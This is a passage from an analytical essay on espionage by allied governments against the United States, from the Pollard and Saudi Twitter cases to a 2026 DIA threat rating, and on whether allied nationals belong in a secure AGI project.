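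Herbig lists Franklin as a volunteer whose recipient was Israel, but discusses him in her chapter on leaks. Both choices are debatable. According to the indictment, one of the lobbyists first called the Pentagon asking for the name of an Iran specialist, so Franklin did not simply volunteer. He pleaded guilty and in 2006 was sentenced to more than 12 years in prison. In 2009 prosecutors dropped the case against the lobbyists, and the judge then reduced Franklin's sentence to probation, with ten months' confinement outside prison. Israel learned something about American policy from him, but nobody has shown that an Israeli officer directed him.

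The public knows least about Schwartz, because no court tested the Navy's charges against him. Herbig does not say whether Schwartz volunteered or was recruited.

Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter had access to information the kingdom badly wanted, the identities of its anonymous critics, though they held no government secrets. Prosecutors said an official close to Mohammed bin Salman, now crown prince, cultivated two employees in 2014 and 2015. One, Abouammo, an American citizen, managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. He received a luxury watch and about $300,000, and looked up details of accounts critical of the Saudi royal family. The other, Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen and engineer, viewed the data of more than 6,000 accounts in about six months.

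In late 2015 the FBI alerted Twitter. Managers confronted Alzabarah and sent him home, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. Abouammo had already left the company. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Abouammo of acting as a Saudi agent, among other charges. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to consider a side issue, whether prosecutors could try him in California for a document he had falsified in Seattle.

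Alzabarah comes closer to an allied insider than anyone else in the table, although he had no government clearance and no agreement between states covered him. He was a national of a partner state, and the American company that hired him knew this. His job gave him far wider access to users' data than his work required, so he did not need to break into anything. Saudi officials also had leverage over him that they lacked over Abouammo, because he had family in the kingdom and had gone to America on a Saudi scholarship.

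### Offers that reached the FBI

In April 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, an engineer in the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, tried to sell restricted documents on submarine reactors to a foreign government. He posted the government a package of them, with instructions for setting up a secret relationship. The New York Times later identified the country as Brazil, which has close defence ties to the United States and is trying to build its own nuclear-powered submarine.

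The FBI obtained the package that December. Its agents then posed as Brazilian officers, paid Toebbe in cryptocurrency and collected memory cards that he left at agreed spots, one of them inside half a peanut butter sandwich. His wife Diana, a schoolteacher, kept watch. To reassure him, the FBI arranged a signal at a building in Washington associated with Brazil, which suggests that the country helped with the operation as well as reporting the offer. The couple pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass on restricted nuclear data. In November 2022 a judge sentenced Jonathan to more than 19 years in prison and Diana, who had tried to get him to lie for her, to more than 21.

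The package reached the FBI more than eight months after it was mailed, and nobody has explained the delay. It may have sat unread in the wrong office during the pandemic, or Brazilian officials may have spent some of that time deciding what to do with it. They may also have kept copies. Even so, they turned in a source who could have saved them years of work on a reactor.

Laatsch worked on computers for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, in the division that looks for disloyal employees. In March 2025, according to prosecutors, he emailed a friendly government to offer classified material, writing that he did not share the values of the Trump administration. The FBI learned of the email, and an agent replied, posing as the foreign government. Laatsch allegedly copied secrets onto notepaper by hand, smuggled the pages out in his socks, and left a memory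 drive in a Virginia park. He wanted to become a citizen of the other country. Agents arrested him on 29 May 2025, and prosecutors charged him with attempting to pass defence information to a foreign government.

Prosecutors did not name the country or the source of the tip. The tip most likely came from the recipient, the only party certain to have read the email, but it could also have come from American surveillance of a friendly embassy's communications. Brazil is therefore the better-supported example of a government that turned down stolen secrets.

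### Influence and the Terry case

The case against Sue Mi Terry was about influence more than secrets. She left the CIA in 2008 and worked at the White House and then at think tanks, where she became a well-known commentator on Korea. According to the 2024 indictment, a South Korean intelligence officer posing as a diplomat first contacted her in 2013, and over the next ten years his successors gave her designer handbags, a coat, expensive dinners and at least $37,000 for a programme she ran. In return, she allegedly wrote articles along lines they suggested and introduced them to congressional staff.

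One episode came close to ordinary spying. In June 2022 Terry attended an off-the-record meeting on Korea with the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. Prosecutors said that afterwards she got into a South Korean embassy car and let her handler photograph her notes. The charges did not accuse her of passing classified information. Scholars and diplomats trade impressions of such meetings all the time, so her lawyers could present the relationship as normal work, though the gifts make that harder to accept.

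The charges against Terry are due to be dropped in 2027 if she keeps to her agreement, and the dispute is now mainly about what to call the relationship. It is hard to decide whether to count the case as spying, because the charges don't allege that any classified document changed hands, yet a foreign intelligence service cultivated a well-connected American for a decade and learned what a cabinet secretary was saying in private.

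### South Korea on the Energy Department's list

The Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, keeps a list of "sensitive" countries whose nationals need extra checks before they visit or work at its sites. In January 2025 it added South Korea to the list's lowest category. The decision became public in March and caused alarm in Seoul, where many people assumed it was a response to talk of South Korea building nuclear weapons.

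South Korea's foreign ministry said the Americans had given a different reason, information security at one of the department's laboratories. Joseph Yun, the senior American diplomat in Seoul, likewise spoke of South Korean visitors mishandling sensitive information. Neither government has said exactly what happened. The best-known possible cause is an incident that the department's inspector general had reported to Congress. A contractor at Idaho National Laboratory tried to board a flight to South Korea with reactor design software that he was not allowed to export, and investigators found that he had been in touch with a foreign government. The laboratory dismissed him. The public summary did not name that government, and a single contractor seems a weak reason for listing a whole country, so there may have been other incidents.

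The listing took effect on 15 April 2025 despite South Korean requests to reverse it, and Seoul was still seeking its removal later that year. Israel, Taiwan and India are also on the list. Listing does not bar scientists from these countries, thousands of whom have worked with the laboratories. The department has in effect decided that nationals of a friendly state can enter a sensitive programme if officials screen each of them more carefully.

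### The "critical" rating for Israel

On 5 June 2026 NBC News reported that the DIA had raised its counterintelligence threat level for Israel to "critical", the highest on its scale. According to Dawn's *Pentagon raised threat of Israeli spying on US to highest level* (2026), NBC's sources were two serving US officials and a former one, all anonymous. They described an internal DIA message that one of the serving officials had seen. The Jerusalem Post's *US raises threat level for Israeli espionage to highest ever* says the message reportedly came with a seven-page brief that included charts.

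The next day, The New York Times named the alleged targets. According to Ynet's *The senior US officials Israel allegedly spied on* (2026), they were Steve Witkoff, President Trump's special envoy; Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official; and Michael DiMino, a deputy of Colby's who oversees Middle East policy. The United States and Israel had gone to war together against Iran on 28 February, but by June they disagreed about how to end the war. American officials thought Israel wanted to track Trump's shifting position on peace talks. If prosecutors were right about where Franklin's information went, Israel had sought much the same thing from it two decades earlier.

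The newspaper also reported that American security staff in Israel had found surveillance software on their phones. The DIA report said Israeli military intelligence officers were caught planting a listening device at DIA headquarters in 2021. Officers of Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, allegedly tried to plant another in a US Secret Service vehicle in 2025. The DIA dated the increase in spying to late 2024, when the Biden administration was pressing Israel to limit its operations in Gaza. Ynet adds that some officials had made themselves easy targets by discussing national security on personal phones and flying on private aircraft.

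Both governments denied the story. Israel's embassy called it "completely false" and said Israel collects intelligence on its enemies, not its allies. A White House official told NBC that the network's source knew nothing of the matter. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Pentagon, whose agency had supposedly issued the rating, declined to comment. The embassy's statement is hard to take literally, since Israel has admitted running Pollard. Each government also had a strong reason to deny a quarrel with its partner during a war.

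The German intelligence writer Erich Schmidt-Eenboom told DW that the leak was deliberate, and that Trump wanted a way to put pressure on Israel before the November elections without cutting military aid. He offered no evidence, and the White House's flat denial does not fit his account well. Still, officials who leak an assessment usually want something, and the timing is a reason for caution.

The existence of the message is the best-supported part of the story, because one of NBC's sources had seen it. The incidents are less certain, since nobody has published the brief or any forensic evidence about the phones. Arab News' *Pentagon raises threat of Israeli spying to ‘critical’* (2026) quotes NBC as reporting that Israel's "ability to conduct human espionage and technical collection" had reached a critical level. This rating is narrower than the headlines implied, because it is a judgement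 about what Israel can do and is likely to try, not a finding that any particular secret was lost. Officials told The New York Times that the rating might lead the Pentagon to share less with Israeli officers.

### How American agencies have ranked their allies

The most detailed official comparison of allied spying available to the public is still GAO's 1996 testimony, which relayed the judgements of the FBI and the intelligence agencies about five unnamed allies.

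Country A ran the most aggressive operation of any ally. Several of its citizens were caught stealing technology for making artillery gun tubes, and its agents allegedly took the plans of a classified reconnaissance system from an American company and gave them to a company in Country A. It sought military secrets as well as technology, and sold or traded some of what it obtained. Country B had begun a "massive" effort in the 1960s, but it sought technology that would help its arms exports rather than war plans. Country C had the same motive and did less. Its intelligence service had once helped a company that wanted work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. In Country D, private companies did the collecting. American officials had no sign of spying by Country E, but worried that technology would leak through it to other states.

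Countries A, B, C and D in the GAO testimony are rumoured to be Israel, France, Germany and Japan, respectively. Only the identifications of Israel and France have much evidence beyond the rumour.

These rankings compare allies only with each other, not with Russia or China. A document leaked by Edward Snowden included a wider comparison. According to The Guardian, as cited by DW, it referred to a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, that ranked Israel's service as the third most aggressive against the United States. Public reports have become less specific about allies. In 2011 the government's counterintelligence office named China and Russia in its survey of economic spying, but mentioned allies and partners only as a group.

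The agencies have evidence that outsiders lack, such as intercepted messages and defectors' accounts, so their rankings deserve some weight. But "aggressive" could refer to the number of operations, their boldness or the value of what was taken, and a country could come first on one and fifth on another. The agencies can also rank only the espionage they have detected. GAO warned in 1992 that it was difficult to tell whether a government was behind a particular theft from a company.

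### What the Pentagon's researchers counted

The nearest thing to a count of spies is a database that researchers at the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) have built from press reports, court papers and books. The Pentagon set up the center in 1986 after a run of spy scandals. Herbig's 2017 study is the fourth based on the database.

Most of the people in it spied for hostile states. Among those who began before 1980, 83 per cent of deliveries and attempted deliveries went to the Soviet Union or its Eastern European allies. Among those who began after 1989, the former Soviet bloc's share fell to 13 per cent and the recipients were much more varied. China led with 15, followed by the Soviet Union or Russia with nine and Cuba with seven. Israel, Taiwan, France, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are among the many countries with very few each.

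Herbig's appendix names the recipient for each of the 209 people it covers from 1947 to 2015. If only treaty allies and close defence partners count as friendly, 21 of those people, or one in ten, had a friendly recipient.

| Recipient | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 6 | Jonathan and Anne Pollard, Kadish, Franklin, Stewart Nozette, Noshir Gowadia |
| Philippines | 5 | Michael Allen, Virginia Baynes, Joseph Brown, Wilfredo Garcia, Leandro Aragoncillo |
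| France | 2 | John Charlton, Roy Oakley |
| Taiwan | 2 | Douglas Tsou, Donald Keyser |
| Greece, Japan, Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, United Kingdom | 1 each | Lalas, Ronald Hoffman, Joseph Petersen, Schwartz, Kim, Samuel Morison |

The figure depends heavily on which countries count as friendly. In an earlier count from the same database, covering cases up to 2001, 22 of 149 recipients (15 per cent) were classed as "neutral or friendly", a group that included Ghana, Liberia and post-Soviet Russia.

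An entry in the table also does not mean that the country listed spied. Both French entries came from FBI stings. Charlton, a retired Lockheed engineer, offered papers on Navy stealth and anti-submarine projects to an undercover agent, and Oakley, a worker at a former uranium plant, tried to sell parts to an undercover agent posing as a Frenchman. Nozette, a government scientist, thought he was dealing with Mossad, but the charges against him alleged no wrongdoing by Israel. Morison sent his satellite photographs to a British magazine. Without these four, 17 people remain. One of them, Gowadia, had dealings with eight countries, and another, Aragoncillo, passed documents to opponents of the Philippine president. The table also omits the French intelligence operations with the strongest evidence.

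Those operations are missing because the researchers included only American citizens. Herbig mentions a British publisher of jihadist propaganda who had received a US Navy battle plan, but excludes him because of his nationality. The same rule would exclude Alzabarah, the French recruits at Texas Instruments and Klaus Fuchs. So the best available count of spies leaves out allied insiders.

In other respects the researchers counted broadly, including people who died, fled or received immunity before a trial, and people whom the authorities dealt with administratively, as the Navy did with Schwartz. This makes the count better than a tally of convictions, but it still reflects prosecutors' charging habits. Herbig found that since 2001 prosecutors had charged twice as many people with acting as foreign agents as in any earlier decade, probably because the charge requires less proof of intent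 than espionage does. Such cases could therefore increase even if spying did not.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

Someone deciding whether to admit allied scientists to a secret programme would want to know what share of them will pass its secrets home, but the known cases cannot show this. Suppose A people have access, a fraction r of them pass secrets home, and a fraction d of those cases become public. The number of known cases is then roughly A × r × d. An observer who knows that number and A can work out r × d, but not r without also knowing d.

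To take invented figures, two known cases among 10,000 people would make r × d 1 in 5,000. That would mean 1 person in 5,000 is disloyal if every betrayal comes to light, but 1 in 50 if only one betrayal in a hundred does. So with the same public evidence, a programme with 500 allied staff could expect no spies at the first rate and about ten at the second.

Nobody knows d, even roughly. Herbig assumes that there are spies whom the government has caught but not announced, and more whom it has not caught. Her 2017 edition added 36 people to the 2008 edition, and several of them had begun spying long before 2008, including Marta Velazquez, who started working for Cuba in 1983. Such delays also distort the trends. Herbig welcomed a fall in the share of spies who lasted five years or more, from 37 per cent of those who began before 1980 to 18 per cent of those who began after 1989. But a spy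 who started in 2005 and had not been caught by 2015 would be missing from the second group. The fall may be real, but missing spies like this probably account for part of it.

d is probably lower for friendly governments' spies than for Russia's or China's, because the FBI watches hostile embassies more closely and allied officers have innocent reasons to meet Americans. When an ally is caught, both governments usually want to keep the matter quiet, as Paris and Washington did over the French recruits at IBM. If the 2026 accounts are right, Israeli officers were caught bugging the DIA's headquarters in 2021, and the public heard nothing about it for five years.

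Cases that begin with an offer of secrets distort the record in another way. When a friendly government reports the volunteer, as Brazil did in the Toebbe case, the FBI makes an arrest and the country's name enters the record. Nothing enters the record if the government accepts the offer and handles the agent carefully. A list of cases can therefore make an honest ally look worse than a dishonest one. The Toebbe case also cannot show how often allies report such offers, because nobody can count the offers they accepted.

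The number of people with access is just as much of a problem. The figures for American insiders are rough. Some 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances in 1985 and 2.1 million in 2000, and by any count the known spies among them were a tiny fraction. There is no comparable public total for allied insiders, who include exchange officers, liaison staff, visiting scientists at the laboratories and foreign engineers at defence firms. Their access ranges from a single document to years of daily work. Comparing allies with one another raises the same problem. Israel has six names in Herbig's list and South Korea has one, but nobody can say which is the greater risk without knowing how many Americans were in a position to help each country and how hard the FBI was looking.

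Officials with access to the files could produce a better count, because they know how many allied staff particular programmes have admitted, how many came under suspicion and how many they quietly sent home. Their count would still miss anyone whom nobody suspected.

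## The case for keeping allied insiders away from AGI secrets

Nobody knows what share of allied insiders would betray an AGI project, but a person who wants to exclude them doesn't need to know. He can argue that a single betrayal might cost so much that even a small chance of one is too high. The argument runs as follows:

1. Friendly states spy on the United States when the prize is large enough.
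2. AGI would be the largest prize yet.
3. Someone with authorised access can take secrets far more cheaply than an outsider can.
4. Nobody can recall a copied model, or a method that someone has learned.
5. The United States should therefore refuse allied nationals access.

No published author seems to have made this whole argument from the Pollard, Kim and French cases. This section pieces it together from the views of counterintelligence and clearance officials, who wrote about friendly governments without AGI in mind, and of AI security writers, who worry mostly about China.

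### Who would refuse access

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' appeal board, which hears appeals over Pentagon security clearances, gave the best official statement of the reasoning in *ISCR Case No. 00-0317* (2002). The applicant, a naturalised American from an unnamed democracy, was willing to bear arms for his native country as long as it was not in conflict with the United States. A judge had approved his clearance, partly because the country was not hostile. The board reversed the decision, writing that relations between nations can shift unexpectedly, that friendly nations can disagree profoundly with the United States over their vital interests, and that some past espionage had been for countries that were not hostile.

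The board's main concern was a conflict of duties. If his native country wanted secret information for its own security and the United States had declined to share it, he would face what the board called a "serious quandry" [sic]. The board held that the government did not have to wait to see what he would do. An allied insider would face the same conflict from his first day, as a citizen of the other country and perhaps its employee. The board was not considering such people, so applying its reasoning to them is part of the reconstruction.

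Government lawyers have also cited past spy cases in disputes over other people's clearances. According to J. Weekly, they cited the Franklin case in at least three disputes over ties to Israel. The Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Influence, Israel and the Security Clearance Process* reports that in 47 Israel-related cases between 1996 and early 2006, 18 applicants received clearances and 29 did not. The lawyer who studied the cases found the outcomes unpredictable. In *ISCR Case No. 15-05466*, Matchinski (2017) granted a clearance to a man whose sister lived in Israel. She accepted that Israel had used Pollard as a spy, but gave past spy cases little weight because neither the applicant nor his family had any part in them. All these applicants were American citizens.

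In June 2026 the US government briefly shut allies out of two advanced AI models. The Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the European Union lost access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it days earlier. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption. An American official replied that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", according to the New York Post's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). The Commerce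 Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

The order shows that an American administration was willing to treat Britain like any other foreign country, but not that it feared British spying. The order followed suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). Anthropic said the government had cited a possible way around the models' safeguards. The order also concerned the use of finished models, which reveals much less than working inside the project that builds them. In a closer precedent, officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, according to Just Security, citing The Information. They dropped the idea after the industry objected.

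Writers on AI security have not proposed excluding allies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls for extreme vetting and constant monitoring in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 manifesto *Situational Awareness*. The countries he names as threats are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to *AGI as National Security*, a summary of his views, he also expects the United States to form a democratic coalition modeled on the Quebec Agreement, the 1943 pact that brought British scientists into the atomic bomb project.

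In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) say that powers other than China have probably penetrated American AI companies too. They still want a government project to vet and clear foreign researchers, because so many of the best come from abroad. In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the Energy Department to expel foreigners from its laboratories to protect the Genesis Mission, a government AI programme. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the senators meant Chinese nationals.

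### Whether allies would spy for AGI

The Los Angeles Times article on friendly spying argued that allies steal "whatever they think they need that we won't give them". Ariel Sharon, then an Israeli minister, defended the Pollard operation by saying that Israel did not get all the information it needed from the United States. A former senior American intelligence official told the newspaper that the United States followed the same rule, and that a nation uses spies against any target when a policymaker absolutely needs information and has no other way to get it. On this view, an ally refrains from spying only while it can manage without the secret. A government might conclude that it could not manage without AGI secrets if it believed that AGI would decide its security and prosperity and that Washington meant to keep the technology to itself.

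Stealing AGI secrets would also save an ally an unusually large amount of money. GAO explained in 1996 that an ally with stolen American technology could build advanced weapons without paying for the research, and then sell them abroad more easily. This motive grows with the cost of the research. Aschenbrenner predicts that AI will become the top priority of every intelligence agency in the world. He offers no evidence about allied agencies in particular, but the argument for exclusion would hold even if only a few of them made AI their top priority.

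The evidence of spying is much stronger for some allies than for others. According to Major and Oleson, Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, said in 2007 that 140 foreign intelligence services were trying to penetrate the United States or its organisations abroad. The country has far fewer enemies than that. But the *Annual Report to Congress on Foreign Economic Collection and Industrial Espionage, FY07* attributed most of the targeting to fewer than ten nations, including some allies. When The Washington Times (2011) asked which allies had exploited their access, Brenner named the French and the Israelis.

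Britain, Canada and Australia, which the United States might well invite first, barely appear in the public cases of allies spying on it. A supporter of exclusion can correctly reply that nobody has tested these countries' restraint against a prize like AGI. But that makes the case against them a guess about the future, unlike the case against France and Israel, which is based on evidence.

### What authorised access is worth to a spy

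The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011) wrote that some allies and partners "use their broad access to US institutions" to acquire sensitive technology, mainly through "aggressive elicitation", which means drawing information out of people in conversation. A government whose own scientist already works on an AGI project doesn't have to break into a guarded network or find and recruit someone inside, as an outsider would. The scientist can also meet that government's officials without arousing suspicion.

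*AI Security Priorities* (2026) says a single disloyal insider could steal years of research in minutes. It cites advice from the research institute RAND that AI companies should give fewer people access to sensitive systems. That advice applies equally to Americans and foreigners, so a project could also follow it by cutting posts held by Americans.

Supporters of exclusion have good reason to doubt that a project could admit allied scientists and keep them away from the model weights for long. Kim at the Navy and Alzabarah at Twitter could both see far more than their jobs required, and a fast-moving AI project would face constant pressure to let colleagues see each other's work. Monitoring might catch an insider who abused his access, but perhaps only after he had passed secrets on.

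### How AGI secrets differ from Pollard's documents

Pollard had to carry paper out in suitcases, but digital storage has removed most of that labour. Dongfan Chung, an aerospace engineer who spied for China, had 250,000 pages of sensitive documents in his house when he was arrested, enough to fill nearly four filing cabinets. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive pointed out that the pages would all fit on one cheap CD.

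Model weights are also easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A project can ban such drives and limit how fast data leaves its network, but a thief who gets past those controls could take the whole model on one drive.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the product itself, whereas stolen documents only contain descriptions, which go out of date. Aschenbrenner compares the theft of weights to the Nazis receiving an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison is somewhat too strong, because the thief would still need enough computing hardware to run the model, and newer models would overtake it. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research, because the thief could use it to build the next model.

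An insider can take algorithmic secrets without copying any files. Researchers at leading AI companies told Harris and Harris that some individual ideas could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. In their report's hypothetical example, stolen methods cut the cost of a model from $10 billion to $1 billion.

Even so, organisations can protect secrets of this kind. Several people had told Aschenbrenner that they could destroy a trading firm's advantage with an hour's conversation, yet such firms keep their methods secret. He thinks only dozens of people at a company need to know how to implement any one breakthrough. A project could therefore withhold the details from most of its staff, both American and allied. This would offer less protection against allied scientists invited to work on the breakthroughs themselves.

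Either kind of theft might give an ally an independent capability. Pollard gave Israel satellite photographs, but not the means to take new ones. An ally with the weights, or with the methods and enough hardware to train its own model, could stop depending on Washington. It could then ignore American limits on military use or skip safety tests that the United States considered essential. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that theft of the weights takes a model out of its developer's control. The harm would depend on the ally. Some Americans might welcome a second democracy with AGI, though a hostile state would then have one more place from which to steal the model.

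The United States could not get back all the documents Pollard stole either, since Israel returned only some of them. But after a spy's arrest, officials can change a code, move an agent or alter a war plan, and the stolen papers lose much of their value. No such measure would stop a stolen model from working, and the United States could only try to build a better one. A risk that officials accept when they share intelligence reports with an ally might therefore be too high for model weights.

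### The objection that the spies were Americans

Pollard, Kim, Kadish and Franklin were all US citizens, so a ban on foreigners would have stopped none of them. It would not have stopped Edward Snowden either, the American contractor who leaked the NSA's secrets. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* quotes Anne Neuberger, the agency's chief risk officer after his leak, as saying that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". The NSA responded by treating everyone as a potential risk. An AGI project would have to do the same even if it employed only Americans.

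Supporters of exclusion can answer that most of the known spies were Americans because Americans had access. Full clearances go only to citizens, so a friendly service that wanted a source in naval intelligence had little choice but to use an American. When American companies gave foreigners access, France used its own citizens at Texas Instruments and Saudi Arabia used one of its own at Twitter. The Pentagon's database of spies also leaves out foreigners by design. So the scarcity of allied insiders among the known spies is poor evidence that allied insiders are safe, though it doesn't show that they are more dangerous than Americans.

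Allied insiders also add to the number of people who might leak. Suppose, using invented figures, that a project employs 2,000 Americans, of whom one in 1,000 would leak its secrets, and 200 allied staff, of whom one in 200 would. The project can expect two American leakers and one allied leaker, so excluding the allied staff reduces the expected total from three to two.

But the project may need those 200 people's work. If it hires 200 more Americans instead, it can expect 2.2 leakers, so excluding allied staff reduces the expected number by 0.8 rather than 1. Unless the project can do without the extra staff, exclusion reduces the risk only if allied staff are more likely to leak than the Americans who would replace them.

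The best argument for keeping allied insiders away from AGI secrets is that many would owe duties to another government. An allied official on loan to the project has superiors at home who control his career, so his government would not have to threaten him to get secrets. The clearance board insisted in 2002 that judges consider "noncoercive" influence as well as pressure, and a request from an official's own ministry is a very effective form of noncoercive influence.

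American export law rests on a similar assumption about foreign employees. When a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, as an article in Just Security explains. The article nevertheless favors having companies vet such employees rather than exclude them.

The argument from duty is strong for a serving officer or a government scientist who reports to a ministry, but weak for a Canadian engineer who has worked in California for twenty years and has no contact with his government. Pollard and Kim also show that an American can feel bound to another country without owing it any formal duty. The argument therefore supports excluding people who answer to an allied government much more clearly than excluding everyone with a foreign passport.

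## The case for admitting allies despite the record

Someone can accept that friendly governments have spied on the United States and still want allied scientists inside an AGI project. On this view, all capable states, including the United States, spy on their friends. Governments have kept working together after such cases came to light because the partnership was worth more to them than the stolen secrets. Allies could bring an AGI project money, chips, skilled people and legitimacy. A supporter would therefore respond to the record with safeguards, such as limits on what each ally sees, rather than exclude allies.

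Like the case for exclusion, this argument has to be pieced together from sources on different subjects. Retired intelligence chiefs made the first half in the months after Pollard's arrest. The second half comes from recent proposals for an allied AGI project, which treat spying mainly as a threat from hostile states.

### Helms and Colby on spying among friends

*Spy on allies, but don’t get caught*, a December 1985 Associated Press article by Brumley, contrasted the answers that two former CIA directors, Richard Helms and William Colby, gave reporters about Pollard. Helms said in a television interview that "The only sin in espionage is getting caught", and that he was not at all surprised that friends spied on the United States. Colby said an agency had to weigh the possible gain against the risk, and "With an ally, the answer is usually, no."

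Helms and Colby held fairly similar views on spying on allies. In *Spying Among Friends*, a Baltimore Sun report (Lewthwaite, 1985), Helms said that allies usually don't spy on each other, but that a little spying might occasionally be the only way to learn something important, and a government would decide "on a case-by-case basis". Colby told the same reporter, "You would be out of your mind if you spied on Canada", since an American who wanted to know something could go and ask. He added that other countries were more secretive. Helms emphasised how badly a government needed the information, while Colby emphasised how much it stood to lose if the ally found out.

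Stansfield Turner, another former director, also took spying by friendly governments for granted. "Of course it goes on", he said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Pollard spy case's larger issue* (1986). He thought a country had less to gain from spying on a closer friend, and he could not see what Israel had gained from Pollard.

These men made allied spying sound like a manageable nuisance. According to *Spying*, a January 1986 newspaper article, one unwritten rule was never to offer money to informants in a friendly country. Israel broke that rule with Pollard, though South Korea is not known to have offered Kim money. George Carver, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that governments hush up most bungled cases and that dropping a hint is sometimes enough to end the problem.

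Colby's reasoning is less reassuring when the secret is AGI. He told The Christian Science Monitor that any operation had to be judged by the importance of the information, the likelihood of exposure, and the consequences of exposure. A government that expected AGI to decide its future could apply the same test and choose to spy on its closest ally. The former directors' remarks are good evidence that an alliance can survive spying, but not that an ally would refrain from spying when the secret is this important.

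### American spying on allies

The United States also has a long record of spying on friendly governments. Engelberg reported that a National Security Agency employee told the Dutch government in the 1950s that the agency was listening to Dutch diplomatic messages. In February 1985 Spain asked two American diplomats to leave on suspicion of espionage. A former State Department official said American policy barred spying on Israel, but the CIA's 1979 study of Israeli intelligence drew partly on the agency's "covert assets". In 1995 France accused CIA officers of espionage.

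An unnamed former official offered Brumley Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona as an example of what might lead the United States to spy on a friend. In the 1970s the United States badly wanted to know whether the plant could produce weapons-grade uranium, and Israel refused to say. The official would not tell Brumley whether Washington then sent an agent. This is the example closest to AGI, because it involved a strategic technology that a friend would not discuss.

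The best-known allied target of American spying is Angela Merkel, Germany's chancellor from 2005 to 2021. In 2013 the public learned that the NSA had been monitoring her mobile phone for years, and she replied that eavesdropping among friends was simply not done, according to heise online's *Eavesdropping among friends is okay*. The Intercept (2014) reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden put her on a list of 122 targeted leaders. A White House spokeswoman said the government was not monitoring Merkel and would not do so in future. The spokeswoman did not deny past monitoring, and she declined to rule out spying on other senior German officials. The Snowden documents also described British operatives hacking into the servers of German satellite-communications companies.

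James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told Congress in October 2013 that learning foreign leaders' intentions had been a basic task throughout his 50 years in intelligence, according to RFE/RL. He also said that allies had "absolutely" spied on the United States. Some members of the House Intelligence Committee did not consider this normal. Jan Schakowsky asked why nobody had told them about the eavesdropping on heads of state, which she said could put the country in a difficult position.

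Germany was doing much the same. Its foreign intelligence service, the BND, monitored email addresses at the White House between 1998 and 2006, using about 4,000 search terms, according to documents described in DW's *German intelligence 'spied on White House'* (2017). Other targets included the State Department, the Treasury and the Air Force. In January 2026 heise online relayed a German journalist's finding that the BND had also regularly listened to President Obama's calls from Air Force One. If that is right, the eavesdropping happened while Merkel was chancellor, though the finding does not show that she knew.

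The United States spies on allies such as Germany, so it is hard to argue that a government which spies on the United States cannot be a real friend. But an official guarding AGI secrets cares about whether they will leak, not about being fair to other countries, and the fact that everyone spies makes a leak more likely. The precedents for forgiveness also mostly involve spying on what leaders say and intend. Listening to Merkel's phone, for example, told the United States what she was thinking but did not give it any German technology.

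Alliances have survived these exposures. Within weeks of Pollard's arrest, Lewthwaite found the Reagan administration still ready to treat Israel as a close and trusted ally. FIIA's *Transatlantic intelligence ties remain strong* reports that French and American services kept working together through the bitter quarrel over the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that France supplied critical intelligence on terrorism. That quarrel, however, was over policy rather than espionage. An alliance can also survive while one government quietly stops sharing certain documents with the other, as American officials suggested the Pentagon might do after the 2026 rating for Israel.

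### What allies would bring

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) makes the most detailed case for an allied project. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and private companies, in which Washington would make the final decisions. The partners would share the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars for a single computing cluster. Allies also control much of the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML makes essential machinery, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and companies in South Korea and Japan supply other parts of the chain. Britain and Canada have AI researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of cheap electricity.

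The model for an allied project is the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's financial contribution helped determine how much technology it received and how soon it got the aircraft. Belfield also expects such a project to be safer because Washington would have to consult its partners. That would make it harder for a single leader to act recklessly or plan a surprise attack in secret, so rival states would have less to fear.

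Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, including legitimacy and safety, and last on feasibility. It comes second on security, behind a purely national project. The rankings are one author's judgement, but they mean that a leading advocate of including allies accepts that a purely national project would be more secure.

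To narrow the gap, Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States and have American security agencies run the physical, computer and personnel security. The United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its Five Eyes partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have satisfied it that they can protect the material. Belfield also points out that Klaus Fuchs was one of many atomic spies and that several of the others were American. But Belfield is concerned with a hostile state stealing secrets through an ally. An ally that wanted the secrets for itself, as France did at Texas Instruments, would be a different problem, because its government might be directing the scientist it had vouched for.

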